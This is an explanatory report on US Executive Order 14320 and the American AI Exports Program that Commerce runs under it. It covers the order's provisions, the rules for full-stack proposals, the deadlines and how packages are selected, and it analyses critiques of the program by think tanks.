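# Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack": text and provisions

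## What the order is and the policy it states

Executive Order 14320 directs federal agencies to help American companies sell artificial intelligence abroad in complete bundles, from chips and data centers to finished applications. US President Donald Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on July 28 as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), 90 FR 35393. In the industry, a "stack" is the set of layered technologies that an AI service needs. The order's main provision creates the American AI Exports Program (the Program), in which consortia of companies propose export packages and the Department of Commerce decides which of them get federal backing. Commerce had picked 33 consortia by November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

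On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so official pages now write "SI", though the legal definitions remain the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Documents that agencies had already issued keep their titles, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), so Executive Order 14320 still has "AI" in its name.

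The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that promotes US exports, runs the Program. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has nearly the opposite job, since it writes export controls and issues the licenses that exporters of advanced chips may need. Commerce consults the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on setting up the Program and choosing proposals.

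Trump signed two other AI orders on the same day, one to speed up federal permits for data centers and one against ideological bias in AI models. The White House released its AI Action Plan alongside them. The plan is a strategy document and is not binding by itself. It lists more than 90 actions under three pillars, the third of which is international. The export order turns part of the third pillar into tasks for particular officials. In *Experts React* (2025), a collection of first responses from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Navin Girishankar called the export package innovative but thought the capacity to deliver it was too dispersed across agencies.

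The order has five sections. Section 1 gives the purpose, and section 2 states the policy in a single sentence. Section 3 creates the Program, gives Commerce 90 days to set it up, and lists what a proposal must contain, including the five components of a "full-stack" package. Section 4 puts the Secretary of State in charge of coordinating federal financing and diplomacy to support the packages that Commerce selects. Section 5 sets out the order's legal limits.

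### What the order can and cannot do

A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. Section 5 requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Trump could therefore tell a federal lender to favor AI packages, but he could not enlarge its budget or permit a loan that its charter forbids. Section 5 also preserves any authority that a statute gives to a department or its head, so if Congress authorized an agency's board to decide on loans, the board still does.

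The order does not create any right that a company or person could enforce against the government in court. A consortium that Commerce rejects, or keeps waiting past a deadline, cannot sue under the order, though it might have a claim under another law.

A later president can revoke Executive Order 14320, just as Trump in January 2025 revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which dealt with the safe development of AI. Trump then had officials review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, as the text on CustomsMobile shows. The possibility of revocation is awkward for an export policy whose success depends on foreign governments planning around American equipment for years.

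A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. Representative Randy Fine, a Florida Republican, introduced the *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026), H.R. 6996, on January 9, 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to run a similar consortium program regardless of who is president. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 37 to 7 to send an amended version to the full House. FastDemocracy's page on the act (2026) lists that vote as the last action and shows no passage by either chamber.

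In June, Fine also offered the bill's text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would have attached it to H.R. 8800, a bill from the House Armed Services Committee. The amendment's outcome is unclear. Unlike the order, which contains no measure of success, the amendment would require Commerce to estimate American firms' share of the world's AI chips, data centers and model usage every six months for five years.

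### Two aims and one means

Section 2 sets a policy of "supporting the global deployment of United States-origin AI technologies" in order to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

The order's two aims, extending American leadership in AI and reducing dependence on rivals' technology, usually go together, but a project can serve one without the other. If an American cloud company wins more business from a European bank that would never have bought Chinese technology, American leadership grows, at least in revenue, but nobody's dependence on a rival falls. A small, barely profitable project in a country that was about to sign with a Chinese vendor does more for the second aim than for the first. The order doesn't rank the two, so Commerce has to decide where limited support should go. The Institute for Progress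 (IFP), a think tank that answered Commerce's request for comments in December 2025, wanted the money to go to contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It advised against subsidizing sales in the European Union, where American firms already have strong partners, or in the Gulf, where the campaign for American technology is well under way.

The policy in section 1 covers more than sales. The United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", partly to strengthen ties with allies and partly to "secure our continued technological dominance". Section 4 directs the State Department to promote technical standards, but the order does not mention "governance models" again. The closest provision is a task in section 4 to help partner countries build "pro-innovation" regulatory environments that suit American systems, so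 the governance model to be exported is probably light regulation.

The order's policy differs from the one Trump inherited. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let a group of close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, barred sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped sales to most of the world, including India. BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios (2026), said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the framework had "prevented AI exports" and put India in "a supposed second tier". The rule did put India in a lower tier, but "prevented" is too strong, because it would have limited India's purchases without banning them. Both administrations regarded American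 chips abroad as a source of influence, which Biden's officials meant to protect by limiting supply and Trump's mean to increase by selling more. Section 3 of the order still requires every package to comply with export controls.

### Three terms without a definition

The policy rests on the words "adversaries", "United States-origin" and "deployment", and the order has no definition of any of them.

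The order does not define "adversaries" or mention China, but the omission does little harm because China is widely understood to be the
 main one. Matt Pearl of CSIS found only two fairly offhand references to China in the whole July release, yet he took competition with it to be the main motive. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, likewise takes the Action Plan's "rivals" to mean China alone.

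"United States-origin" is harder to define. Section 3 requires a consortium to describe how much of its hardware comes from American factories but sets no minimum, so it is unclear whether a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan counts as American. Fine's amendment defines adversaries using a list from defense procurement law, which covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also defines the American stack as those parts for which companies with a US parent are key developers, manufacturers or providers, which would include the California chip.

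The most important word is "deployment", which the text allows to be read in two ways. Suppose Kenya's health ministry rents computing power and an AI model from an American cloud company whose servers are in another country. No chip enters Kenya, and the ministry owns none of the technology. If deployment means putting hardware into a customer's hands, the company has not deployed American AI in Kenya, and the deal may not qualify for the Program's support. If deployment means use, the company has deployed it, but American companies were already doing that across much of the world before Trump signed the order. The order lists cloud services among the components and requires a consortium to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, but no answer gets preference over another.

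IFP pointed out this ambiguity to Commerce and asked it to count US-run cloud services wherever the servers are. IFP argued that this would be faster, because a cloud company can often serve a new customer from existing data centers, while a new one can take years to build. It cites a one-gigawatt data center that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. IFP also argued that cloud services allow more control. A cloud operator can check who its customers are, keep records of how they use the computers, and cut them off, while a company that sells chips outright gives up that control when the hardware crosses the border.

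### Technology without dependence

That second argument raises the main objection to the policy, that foreign governments may not want the role section 1 gives them. IFP wrote that "Most countries want American technology, but not American dependency". Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing, and IFP warned that talk of American "dominance", even if it is popular in Washington, could put such customers off.

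Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security made the same point in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (April 2026). Honduras launched a "sovereign AI" platform in November 2025 in the name of national ownership and technological independence. Britain's AI minister defined sovereignty as "strategic leverage". In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that equated AI sovereignty with "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. These statements reflect a fear that Washington could access other countries' data, or that an American company could switch off a service they rely on.

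Declarations commit governments to little, and Scanlon and Chilukuri concede that the definitions are still vague. Governments that speak of independence evidently still buy American technology. MeetKai, a Californian company, built the Honduran platform after entering through the state telecom operator, and by IFP's figures, American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States as of 2025. The fear of a cutoff has some basis, though. GPPi notes that Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them, an episode that a cautious ministry would remember. IFP's own case to Commerce for cloud services also makes customers harder to reassure, because it includes the services' "stickiness", meaning that the seller's commercial success goes together with the customer's long-term dependence on American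 infrastructure.

Kratsios gave the administration's fullest reply in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that no country can build the whole stack alone, so a government that waits for self-sufficiency will fall behind, but it can have "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption". He denied wanting vendor lock-in, and said that buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders and would own the infrastructure American companies built for them ("They build it; it's yours"). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also describes new financing, a Peace Corps program to send technical volunteers, and a National Champions Initiative, under which the Commerce Department would bring partner countries' leading AI companies into the American packages.

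Brookings, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, saw the offer as a willingness to fit American technology to local constraints. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, had complained as the summit opened that Washington was offering sovereignty on its own terms. Scanlon and Chilukuri agreed with him two months later and wanted commitments that a buyer could check. These included support for confidential computing, which lets a government process data on a company's machines without the company being able to read it, and a place in the packages for American open-weight models, which a customer can download and run without an American server.

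They did not side with the buyers on everything. A government that insists on local control can end up less secure. When Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three regional data centers in the United Arab Emirates, the country's rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups abroad, and banking and payments suffered severe outages.

Kratsios's promise of ownership is a good answer for a country that buys a data center, but it does not help the Kenyan ministry in the example above, which rents everything and can lose access if the provider or Washington decides to cut it off. "Deployment" may cover both owned and rented systems, so the order does not commit the government to the ownership he described in New Delhi. The word "dominance" also remains in section 1, and Fine's amendment would make it US policy by statute to "maintain United States dominance in the global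 deployment of artificial intelligence".

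## What a full-stack export proposal must contain

Under section 3(b) of the order, a consortium that wants federal backing must submit a proposal that includes a full-stack AI technology package, names the target countries or regional blocs, explains who will build and run the data centers, describes the federal help the consortium wants, and complies with export controls. The order gives little detail on these requirements, but Commerce supplied more on April 10, 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

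The notice applies to pre-set consortia, which are standing teams that offer a package to foreign markets without needing a named buyer. Almost all the rules on nationality and ownership come from the notice, so Commerce can change them by publishing another, without Trump's signature.

### The five components

Component (A) is hardware and closely related services: AI chips, servers and accelerators (processors specialized for AI calculations), data center storage, cloud services and networking. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls each component a "layer", and its web page *AI Consortia* also includes data center buildings and their cooling systems in Layer 1. No layer includes electricity. An applicant may describe its plans for energy and fiber connections but does not have to, although a data center needs both.

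Component (B), data pipelines and labeling systems, covers the tools that collect, clean and prepare data, including tools for labeling the examples a model learns from. Component (C) covers AI models and systems, from large general-purpose models to small specialized ones. Component (D) covers the measures that secure those models and systems. Commerce wants applicants to name the American cybersecurity standards these measures would meet, or comparable frameworks that suit the target market.

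Component (E) is applications. The order gives software engineering, education, healthcare, agriculture and transportation as examples, and Commerce added finance, law, defense and government administration.

A consortium offering Egyptian farmers a service that recognizes crop disease would need all five layers of the stack: computing capacity, a large set of labeled leaf photographs, a model trained on them, protection against tampering, and a phone app. Commerce has promised to interpret the layers "expansively", so the app could probably be simple. A pre-set consortium must be able to supply all five layers to be included on the government's menu, but it can later sell a customer only some of them.

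### Who can be in a consortium

Every consortium needs an anchor member, the company that leads it and submits the proposal. The anchor must have experience selling abroad, be organized under US law and have its principal place of business in the United States. A foreign group's American subsidiary does not qualify, because Commerce looks at the ultimate parent. Samsung's American subsidiary, for example, could join a consortium but not lead one.

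In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must also be a member of the consortium. Commerce measures value by the factory price of goods and the contract price of services. If one company's servers make up most of the hardware bill, for example, that company has to join. This presumably stops a small American firm from leading a package whose main suppliers have made no commitments. Companies may belong to several consortia at once, so a dominant supplier can be part of many export packages.

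A consortium otherwise needs no particular legal structure or minimum number of members, and one member can cover several layers. Read literally, the notice would let a single company apply as a consortium of one. Salesforce supplies several parts of its package itself, which Stan describes as the cloud architecture, the platform for AI agents and some of the models. Where there are several members, the U.S. Department of Commerce expects them to have agreements with one another, but its *FAQs* only encourage the anchor to submit evidence of them.

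No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a country of concern, which mainly means China. The ban covers companies based in such a country and companies elsewhere with a majority owner from one, so a Texas software firm would be excluded if a Chinese citizen owned most of it. Commerce may have trouble checking this because applicants must describe their largest outside suppliers of hardware, data services and applications, but need not identify smaller subcontractors or local partners unless the hardware calculation requires it.

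Companies from other foreign countries can take part fairly freely in the data, security and application layers. A Dutch data-labeling company or an Israeli security firm, for example, could be the largest supplier in its layer. But a foreign company can be the largest hardware supplier, or provide a model that fails the US ownership test, only if Commerce accepts it as a "National Champion Enterprise".

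Commerce reserves this status for "exceptional cases". After consulting three other departments and OSTP, the Secretary of Commerce must find that the package and the foreign company's part in it advance the US national interest. The status applies only to packages going to the company's home country. Commerce appears to be using it to carry out the National Champions Initiative, which the White House announced in New Delhi.

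### How much of the hardware must be American

The order itself requires only "a description of whether and to what extent" the hardware is made in the United States, so a consortium whose hardware is made entirely abroad could meet this requirement by disclosing that.

Under the notice, Commerce presumes that a proposal is American enough if US content makes up at least 51 percent of the total value of Layer 1. US content is the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and manufacturing-related services.

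An invented package with $100 million of Layer 1 equipment shows how the calculation works:

| Equipment | Value | US content | US value | US value if servers are at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $70m | 40% | $28m | $21m |
| Networking | $10m | 50% | $5m | $5m |
| Storage equipment | $20m | 90% | $18m | $18m |
| Total | $100m | | $51m | $44m |

If the servers have 40 percent US content, the package reaches exactly 51 percent. If the server maker moves some assembly abroad and the servers' US content drops to 30 percent, the package falls to 44 percent. Because servers account for so much of the bill, the consortium could then get back to 51 percent only if all of its networking and storage equipment were entirely American.

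A package at 44 percent loses the presumption, but Commerce does not automatically disqualify it. Officials may ask for changes or decide that the package is in the national interest as it stands. Reaching 51 percent does not entitle a consortium to designation, and mostly means that it has less persuading to do.

The US content of real packages will be harder to calculate. The chip designed in California is made in Taiwan, so its manufacturing does not count as US content, but the notice does not mention chip design, which may be much of what the buyer pays for. Layer 1 also includes cloud services, which are not manufactured, so it is unclear how a definition based on manufacturing would apply to a rented service like the Kenyan health ministry's.

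A proposal may be able to include some Chinese hardware. The notice requires a consortium to disclose any Layer 1 product or service from a Chinese supplier, and the disclosure would have little purpose if Commerce rejected every such package. A Chinese cooling unit might therefore be acceptable, as long as its maker is not a subcontractor, but the notice does not explain how a supplier differs from a subcontractor. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes the call as excluding Chinese companies and technologies, which seems too broad for hardware.

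### Which models qualify

Commerce is strictest about models. US persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds a model's intellectual property, and no owner from a country of concern may control it. The notice relaxes the 51 percent rule for open-weight models, so a foreign one can qualify if a US-owned company deploys, integrates, fine-tunes, secures and supports it.

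American open-weight models, which Scanlon and Chilukuri wanted in the packages, meet the rules without any special treatment. The difficulties begin with foreign ones.

Commerce will not designate a consortium that includes a Chinese open-weight model, even if an American company runs the model on its own servers, retrains parts of it and takes full responsibility for its security. National Champion status does not help, because the bar on members from countries of concern has no exception. The notice does not specify how far an American company must change a Chinese model before it counts as the developer of a new one. Light fine-tuning is presumably not enough, since the ban would otherwise be easy to avoid.

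A consortium may want to offer a French model in France. If the developer is French-owned and keeps its weights private, the model fails the ownership test. It can enter a package only if Commerce accepts the developer as a National Champion Enterprise, and the American anchor must request and justify that status in the proposal. If the developer publishes the weights, a US-owned company can deploy the model in France without the consortium needing an exception.

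If the same French model is offered in Brazil, the National Champion exception does not apply, because Brazil is not the developer's home country. A pre-set package for Brazil can include the model only if its weights are open and a US-owned company offers it. The Program therefore gives a French developer access to third countries only if it gives its weights away and lets an American company do the deployment, which is probably where most of the revenue would be.

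### Markets, operators, support and export controls

The remaining requirements of section 3(b) concern the business arrangements for the package. A proposal must identify "specific target countries or regional blocs". Commerce's version loosens this by also accepting "global" as a target market, but it adds a requirement that applicants describe the foreign competition in each market and explain why their offer would serve US interests there.

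Commerce also indicated that a proposal is generally stronger if it targets a market where demand already exists and American diplomacy could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. This partly ranks the order's two aims, since it favors reducing dependence on China over adding sales in safe markets. The preference is mild, though, because Commerce may designate a package for any market.

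The order also requires proposals to explain, at a high level, which companies will build, own and operate the data centers. Commerce extended this requirement to delivery and support, and expressly allows "cloud, or managed-service arrangements". This is the best evidence so far that Commerce takes "deployment" to include rented services.

Applicants must then list the federal support they want. Commerce suggests options such as introductions to foreign officials, loans, and political risk insurance, but requesting support does not guarantee receiving it.

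Finally, the proposal must comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user restrictions. Commerce asks applicants to identify the items, destinations and uses that might raise compliance problems. A pre-set consortium often has no buyer yet, so preliminary information is enough.

Export controls can depend on who owns the company receiving the chips, as in Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of November 19, requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if those companies meet reporting conditions.

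An American company that owns the data center in São Paulo may be able to avoid this license requirement, but the consortium needs the license if it builds the same data center for a Brazilian owner. This difference is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's promise that buyers would own what American companies built for them. Brazil and Indonesia are two of the contested markets on which IFP wanted Commerce to concentrate.

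### The case for a full stack, and against it

The administration demands a full stack mainly because of Chinese competition. Kratsios has argued that Chinese firms sell turnkey packages, which are easy for a foreign buyer to understand. An American company that offers a ministry excellent chips but leaves it to find a cloud operator, a model and someone to connect them could lose to a worse product that works on delivery. A standing list of packages also gives American diplomats something specific to offer.

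This is plausible for a government with few engineers, but less so for a large bank or telecom company that already knows how to buy technology in parts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objected that companies seldom build general-purpose AI infrastructure for the kinds of application the order lists. A company building a data center in Cairo may expect to rent it to banks, universities and start-ups without knowing which ones. To apply for the Program as a pre-set consortium, it would have to find another partner to add an education or farming product to the proposal, though this may not change what it builds.

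IAPS also warned that a complete bundle leaves little room for local companies, and many governments want a domestic AI industry. Commerce has partly addressed this objection by letting customers buy some layers without the others and letting local firms help with installation, training and maintenance. But a local company that keeps its model's weights private still needs an exception from the U.S. government to supply the main model.

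IFP objected to the consortium because it thought large firms did not need one. A big cloud company can already sell computing power, models and applications together, and hire partners for the rest under ordinary contracts. Forming a consortium may also create a legal risk, since the International Trade Administration gives members no immunity from antitrust law. A small data-labeling company has more to gain, because a partner with offices abroad could introduce it to buyers it could not reach alone.

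The requirement may also favor the companies that need help least, since those best able to cover all five layers often already sell worldwide. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to treat the Program as economic statecraft and not as a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway", but covering five layers does not show that a deal depends on federal support.

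### Single deals without a full stack

Commerce has a second route for companies that want to sell only part of the stack. According to Stan, on-demand applications, which are for single deals, were due to open on November 30, 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) described this route in March, stating that on-demand consortia "need only cover the stack layers required for the specific deal". The announcement presented both pre-set and on-demand consortia as part of the April call, but the April notice invited only pre-set consortia and left the on-demand rules for later.

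In the March version, an on-demand consortium would respond to an opportunity "identified by the Program". By November the wording may have become more open, which could allow companies to propose deals they had found themselves. *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), from the Chinese newswire 财联社, quotes Commerce as inviting applications for specific export opportunities based on identified demand in international markets.

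The on-demand route makes commercial sense but is hard to reconcile with the order. For example, a Polish hospital network that already has a data center might want to buy only a diagnostic model, security software and an application for its doctors, and an on-demand consortium could supply just those. But under section 3(b), in the Federal Register text, "each proposal must" include a full-stack package, which the section defines as encompassing all five components. Section 3(a) also describes the Program as support for full-stack packages. Commerce does not explain in its March announcement or on its website how a partial proposal meets these terms.

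Section 3(b) is about what the proposal includes, and the hospital's existing data center is not part of the consortium's offer. This weakens the argument that the deal qualifies because the hospital's finished system has all five layers, even if Americans supply only three. Commerce could better argue that it can help with partial deals outside section 3(b), because the order leaves intact its existing power to promote individual exports. But Commerce chose to put on-demand consortia inside the Program, and its March announcement gives them the same selection process as pre-set consortia, with the same officials taking part.

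A court is unlikely to settle the matter, since the order gives nobody a right to sue under it. The question is more likely to come up when a deal seeks federal loans or insurance. The order directs federal lenders and insurers to support "priority AI export packages", and an official who receives the Polish deal could reasonably ask whether it qualifies. The April notice covers only pre-set consortia, so it does not settle the nationality rules for a deal like the Polish one. Unless the on-demand rules repeat the notice's conditions, a single deal might not have to meet the 51 percent hardware test, and a French model with private weights might still be exported to Brazil.

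## The 90-day deadlines and how packages are selected

Section 3 of the order sets two 90-day deadlines. Trump signed the order on July 23, 2025, and Section 3(a) gave Commerce 90 days from that date, until October 21, 2025, to "establish and implement" the Program. Section 3(c) gives companies at most 90 days to apply after Commerce issues its call for proposals.

The second period had no fixed start because section 3(b) requires Commerce to issue the call but sets no date for it. Section 3(d) also sets no date for choosing among the proposals, so the order gave companies that applied on time no deadline for an answer.

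The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026, as the International Trade Administration announced in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), and closed on June 30, giving applicants the full 90 days. The Federal Register did not publish the notice until April 10, so a company that first learned of the call there had 81 days to assemble a consortium and apply.

A time limit on applications suits a menu that Commerce fills all at once better than it suits the on-demand route, where deals can come up at any time. If the opening planned for November 30 counts as a new call, it would close on February 28, 2027, under section 3(c). If the Polish hospital network started looking for suppliers in March, its American bidders would be too late unless Commerce issued another call. The order does not limit how often Commerce can issue calls.

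### Whether Commerce met the first deadline

On the evening of October 21, 2025, the last day of the first 90-day period, the International Trade Administration (ITA) sent out a press release with a link to a new website. Its *Press Releases* page lists the release as "The Department of Commerce Announces American AI Exports Program Implementation". According to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025), companies had expected details of the launch but got a request for information, a document in which an agency asks the public for advice. One industry source called the rollout "extremely underwhelming". The Federal Register published the request a week later, with 28 questions, including who should lead a consortium and when foreign companies should be allowed in. No company could apply to the Program until April 1, 2026, 162 days after the deadline.

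Whether Commerce was late depends on what "implement" means. On a lenient reading, an agency implements a program when it starts work on it, for example by assigning it to an office and consulting on the rules. Section 3 partly supports this reading, because Trump gave a deadline for setting up the Program but not for the call for proposals, though he could have dated both. PYMNTS, a payments news site, described October 21 simply as the deadline for setting up the program. Commerce has also used "implementation" loosely. In March 2026, it presented the coming call as "further implementation".

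IFP took the stricter reading, writing that the call had been "originally due by October 21" and was months behind schedule. Section 3(a) fits this reading because it defines the Program's job as supporting the development and deployment of export packages, which the Program cannot do until it can accept proposals. Reading "implement" to mean that Commerce had to select packages by October 21 would go too far. Commerce would have had to write the rules, collect proposals and judge them all within three months, when the order allows up to three months for collecting proposals alone. Opening the call by that date is a more reasonable minimum.

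In the summary of its request for information, a week after the deadline, Commerce wrote that it "is establishing and implementing the Program". Further down, it wrote that ITA "has established" the Program, but it did not claim to have implemented it. The fairest reading is probably that Commerce established the Program on the last permitted day and implemented it more than five months late.

The delay had some justification. ITA officials told Axios that companies had asked for a request for information before any call for proposals, and that a government shutdown had made the work harder. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, later asked for 15 more days to comment, and ITA moved the deadline from November 28 to December 13, according to Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025).

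ITA received 238 comments, and in its April notice it settled several of the questions it had asked, including those on lead companies and foreign champions. If Commerce had issued the call in October without those answers, companies would have had to guess whether a French model or a Korean server maker was acceptable. The consultation was worthwhile, but Commerce could have started it in August.

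### Who makes the decision

The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, makes the final choice. For setting up the Program, the order required him to consult the Secretary of State and the director of OSTP. For evaluating and selecting proposals, he must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. (The Defense Department now also goes by the name Department of War, which is what ITA calls it in the April notice.)

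The order does not require Lutnick to get the consent of the officials he must consult. If the Energy Department thought a package unrealistic because the target country had no spare electricity, he would have to hear the objection but could select the package anyway. Section 3 also does not require him to consult the federal lenders, so he can select a package before any of them has considered whether to finance it.

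ITA handles the day-to-day work. Its National AI Center, now listed on the agency's website as the National SI Center, receives the proposals. An "AI Exports Team" then checks that they are complete and reviews their substance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

### The national interest test

The International Trade Administration set the standard for choosing between proposals in its April notice, because the order contains none. Commerce will designate any proposal that the Secretary determines to be in the national interest. He considers whether the proposal meets the Program's requirements, whether it could advance the order's policy goals, what national security risks it carries, and how good its cybersecurity is. Commerce does not use a fixed scoring formula, and no single factor has to be decisive.

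ITA did not define "national interest", and its explanation of how the factors work is partly circular. The factors are supposed to help determine the national interest, but their relative weight may vary with "the national interest as determined by the Department". Winter-Levy and Tawil pointed out that ITA explained all four factors in fewer than 70 words.

Under the notice, Commerce tells a company if it was not selected but does not have to give reasons. The company may submit a revised proposal with an explanation of what it has changed. It is unclear whether a company rejected after June 30 could resubmit straight away or would have to wait for another call.

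GPPi warned that such wide discretion allows cronyism, at least in theory. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, a critique of the notice, calls the problem "political gravity", a pull toward deals that officials and well-placed companies want, regardless of the deals' strategic value. Suppose two similar consortia offer packages for Indonesia, and the head of one anchor company is a friend of the president. Commerce could select the friend's package and reject the other without publishing a comparison. Both critiques came out before Commerce had announced any selections, so they describe a risk rather than an actual case of favoritism.

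There is a reasonable case for flexibility, though. The packages differ so much that a single scale could give odd results. A formula that awarded points for the value of American hardware would favor a huge data center over the cloud service that the Kenyan health ministry needs, and companies would design their packages to collect points. Some good reasons for rejecting a package, such as intelligence about a likely customer, also cannot be made public. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that "Discretion has its place" and do not ask for a full rubric, but they want Commerce to name priority markets and explain what evidence it will consider.

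Another weakness of the national-interest test is that companies may propose the countries where selling is easiest. Naming markets would address this. Winter-Levy and Tawil give the example of South Korea, which is an ally and already a customer of American vendors, yet the earliest project promoted under the Program's name was a data center for AI there. Such a project could pass the test but would do little to reduce dependence on China.

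Commerce reduced the risk of favoritism in one respect by setting no limit on the number of packages, so selecting a favored company's package for Indonesia does not in itself exclude a rival's. But if many packages are selected, they will compete later, when officials decide which ones to promote. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the Program's work abroad, has only about 200 people, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). If its staff spend their time on a few favored packages, outsiders will find that harder to notice than an unfair rejection.

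### From 78 applications to 33 packages

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), released a week later. David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, told a congressional hearing in July that this was "probably three times the number of applications that we were estimating internally", which would put the estimate at about 26. But former Commerce officials had expected far more than 78, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites.

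Both accounts may be true, because the current and former officials may have had different expectations. Fogel's estimate was internal, and he had an interest in presenting the figure to Congress as a success. The former officials' expectation is also hard to check, at least from GPPi's brief account, which gives neither their names nor a number.

The count of 78 applications is a rough measure of industry's interest, because one company can lead several. Commerce announced the first 33 designated packages on November 16, 2026, and only 19 companies anchor them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). If the same ratio held for the applications, about 45 companies led them.

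The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Salesforce also leads a consortium, and it told Stan and other reporters that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. These names are weak evidence for the concern that the Program mostly helps companies that can already sell abroad, because news reports tend to pick out famous companies and a small company can join a consortium without leading it. Fogel said small and medium-sized businesses had applied too.

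The 33 packages are 42 percent of the applications. Commerce may have rejected the other 45 or may still be reviewing them. Stan describes the 33 as a first group, so more selections may follow.

### How long the selection took

ITA said in its April notice that it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that. For a proposal that arrived on June 30, the check would have been due by July 21, allowing for the Independence Day holiday, and the decision by around September 19. Commerce announced its selections 58 days after that date. A company that applied on April 1 could have expected a decision by about June 20, almost five months before the announcement.

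These targets were not binding, and the 60 days start only when Commerce considers a proposal complete. Officials could ask for clarification first, which would have delayed the decision. Some companies may have known their result well before November 16, because Commerce notifies successful applicants in writing and could have held the names for a joint announcement. But it probably had not notified anyone by July 6, because ITA still described the Secretary's final determinations as upcoming in its statement that day. Even a company that had applied on the first day was apparently still waiting.

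This makes it hard to tell whether Commerce complied with another part of section 3(c), which requires it to consider proposals "on a rolling basis", meaning as they arrive. Officials may well have started reading the early proposals in April. But if they waited for the last applications before deciding on any, companies gained little by applying early.

The table sets out the duties in section 3 and how far Commerce had carried them out by early December 2026.

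| Section | Who | Duty | Deadline | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Commerce, consulting State and OSTP | Establish and implement the Program | October 21, 2025 | Established on time; open to applicants only from April 1, 2026 |
| 3(b) | Commerce | Issue a public call for proposals | None | Yes, on April 1, 2026, for pre-set consortia |
| 3(c) | Commerce | Require proposals within 90 days of the call | June 30, 2026, for the April call | Yes |
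| 3(c) | Commerce | Consider proposals on a rolling basis | None | Unclear |
| 3(d) | Commerce, consulting State, Defense, Energy and OSTP | Evaluate proposals and select packages | None | Partly: 33 packages announced on November 16, 2026 |

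## What support selected packages get, and from which agencies

Under section 3(d) of the order, the packages that Commerce selects get "priority access" to the support described in section 4. Most of that support comes from outside Commerce. Three other agencies provide the loans, insurance and studies, and section 4 puts the State Department in charge of coordinating them.

### Who coordinates the support

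The coordinating body is the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), a committee of senior officials from several agencies. Joe Biden set it up before the Program existed, by presidential memorandum on June 21, 2024, under section 708 of the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019. The Secretary of State chairs it, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative.

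Section 4(b) lets the heads of the Small Business Administration and OSTP appoint senior officials from their agencies to the group. OSTP, which already advises on selecting packages, can therefore also take part when the group discusses how to finance them.

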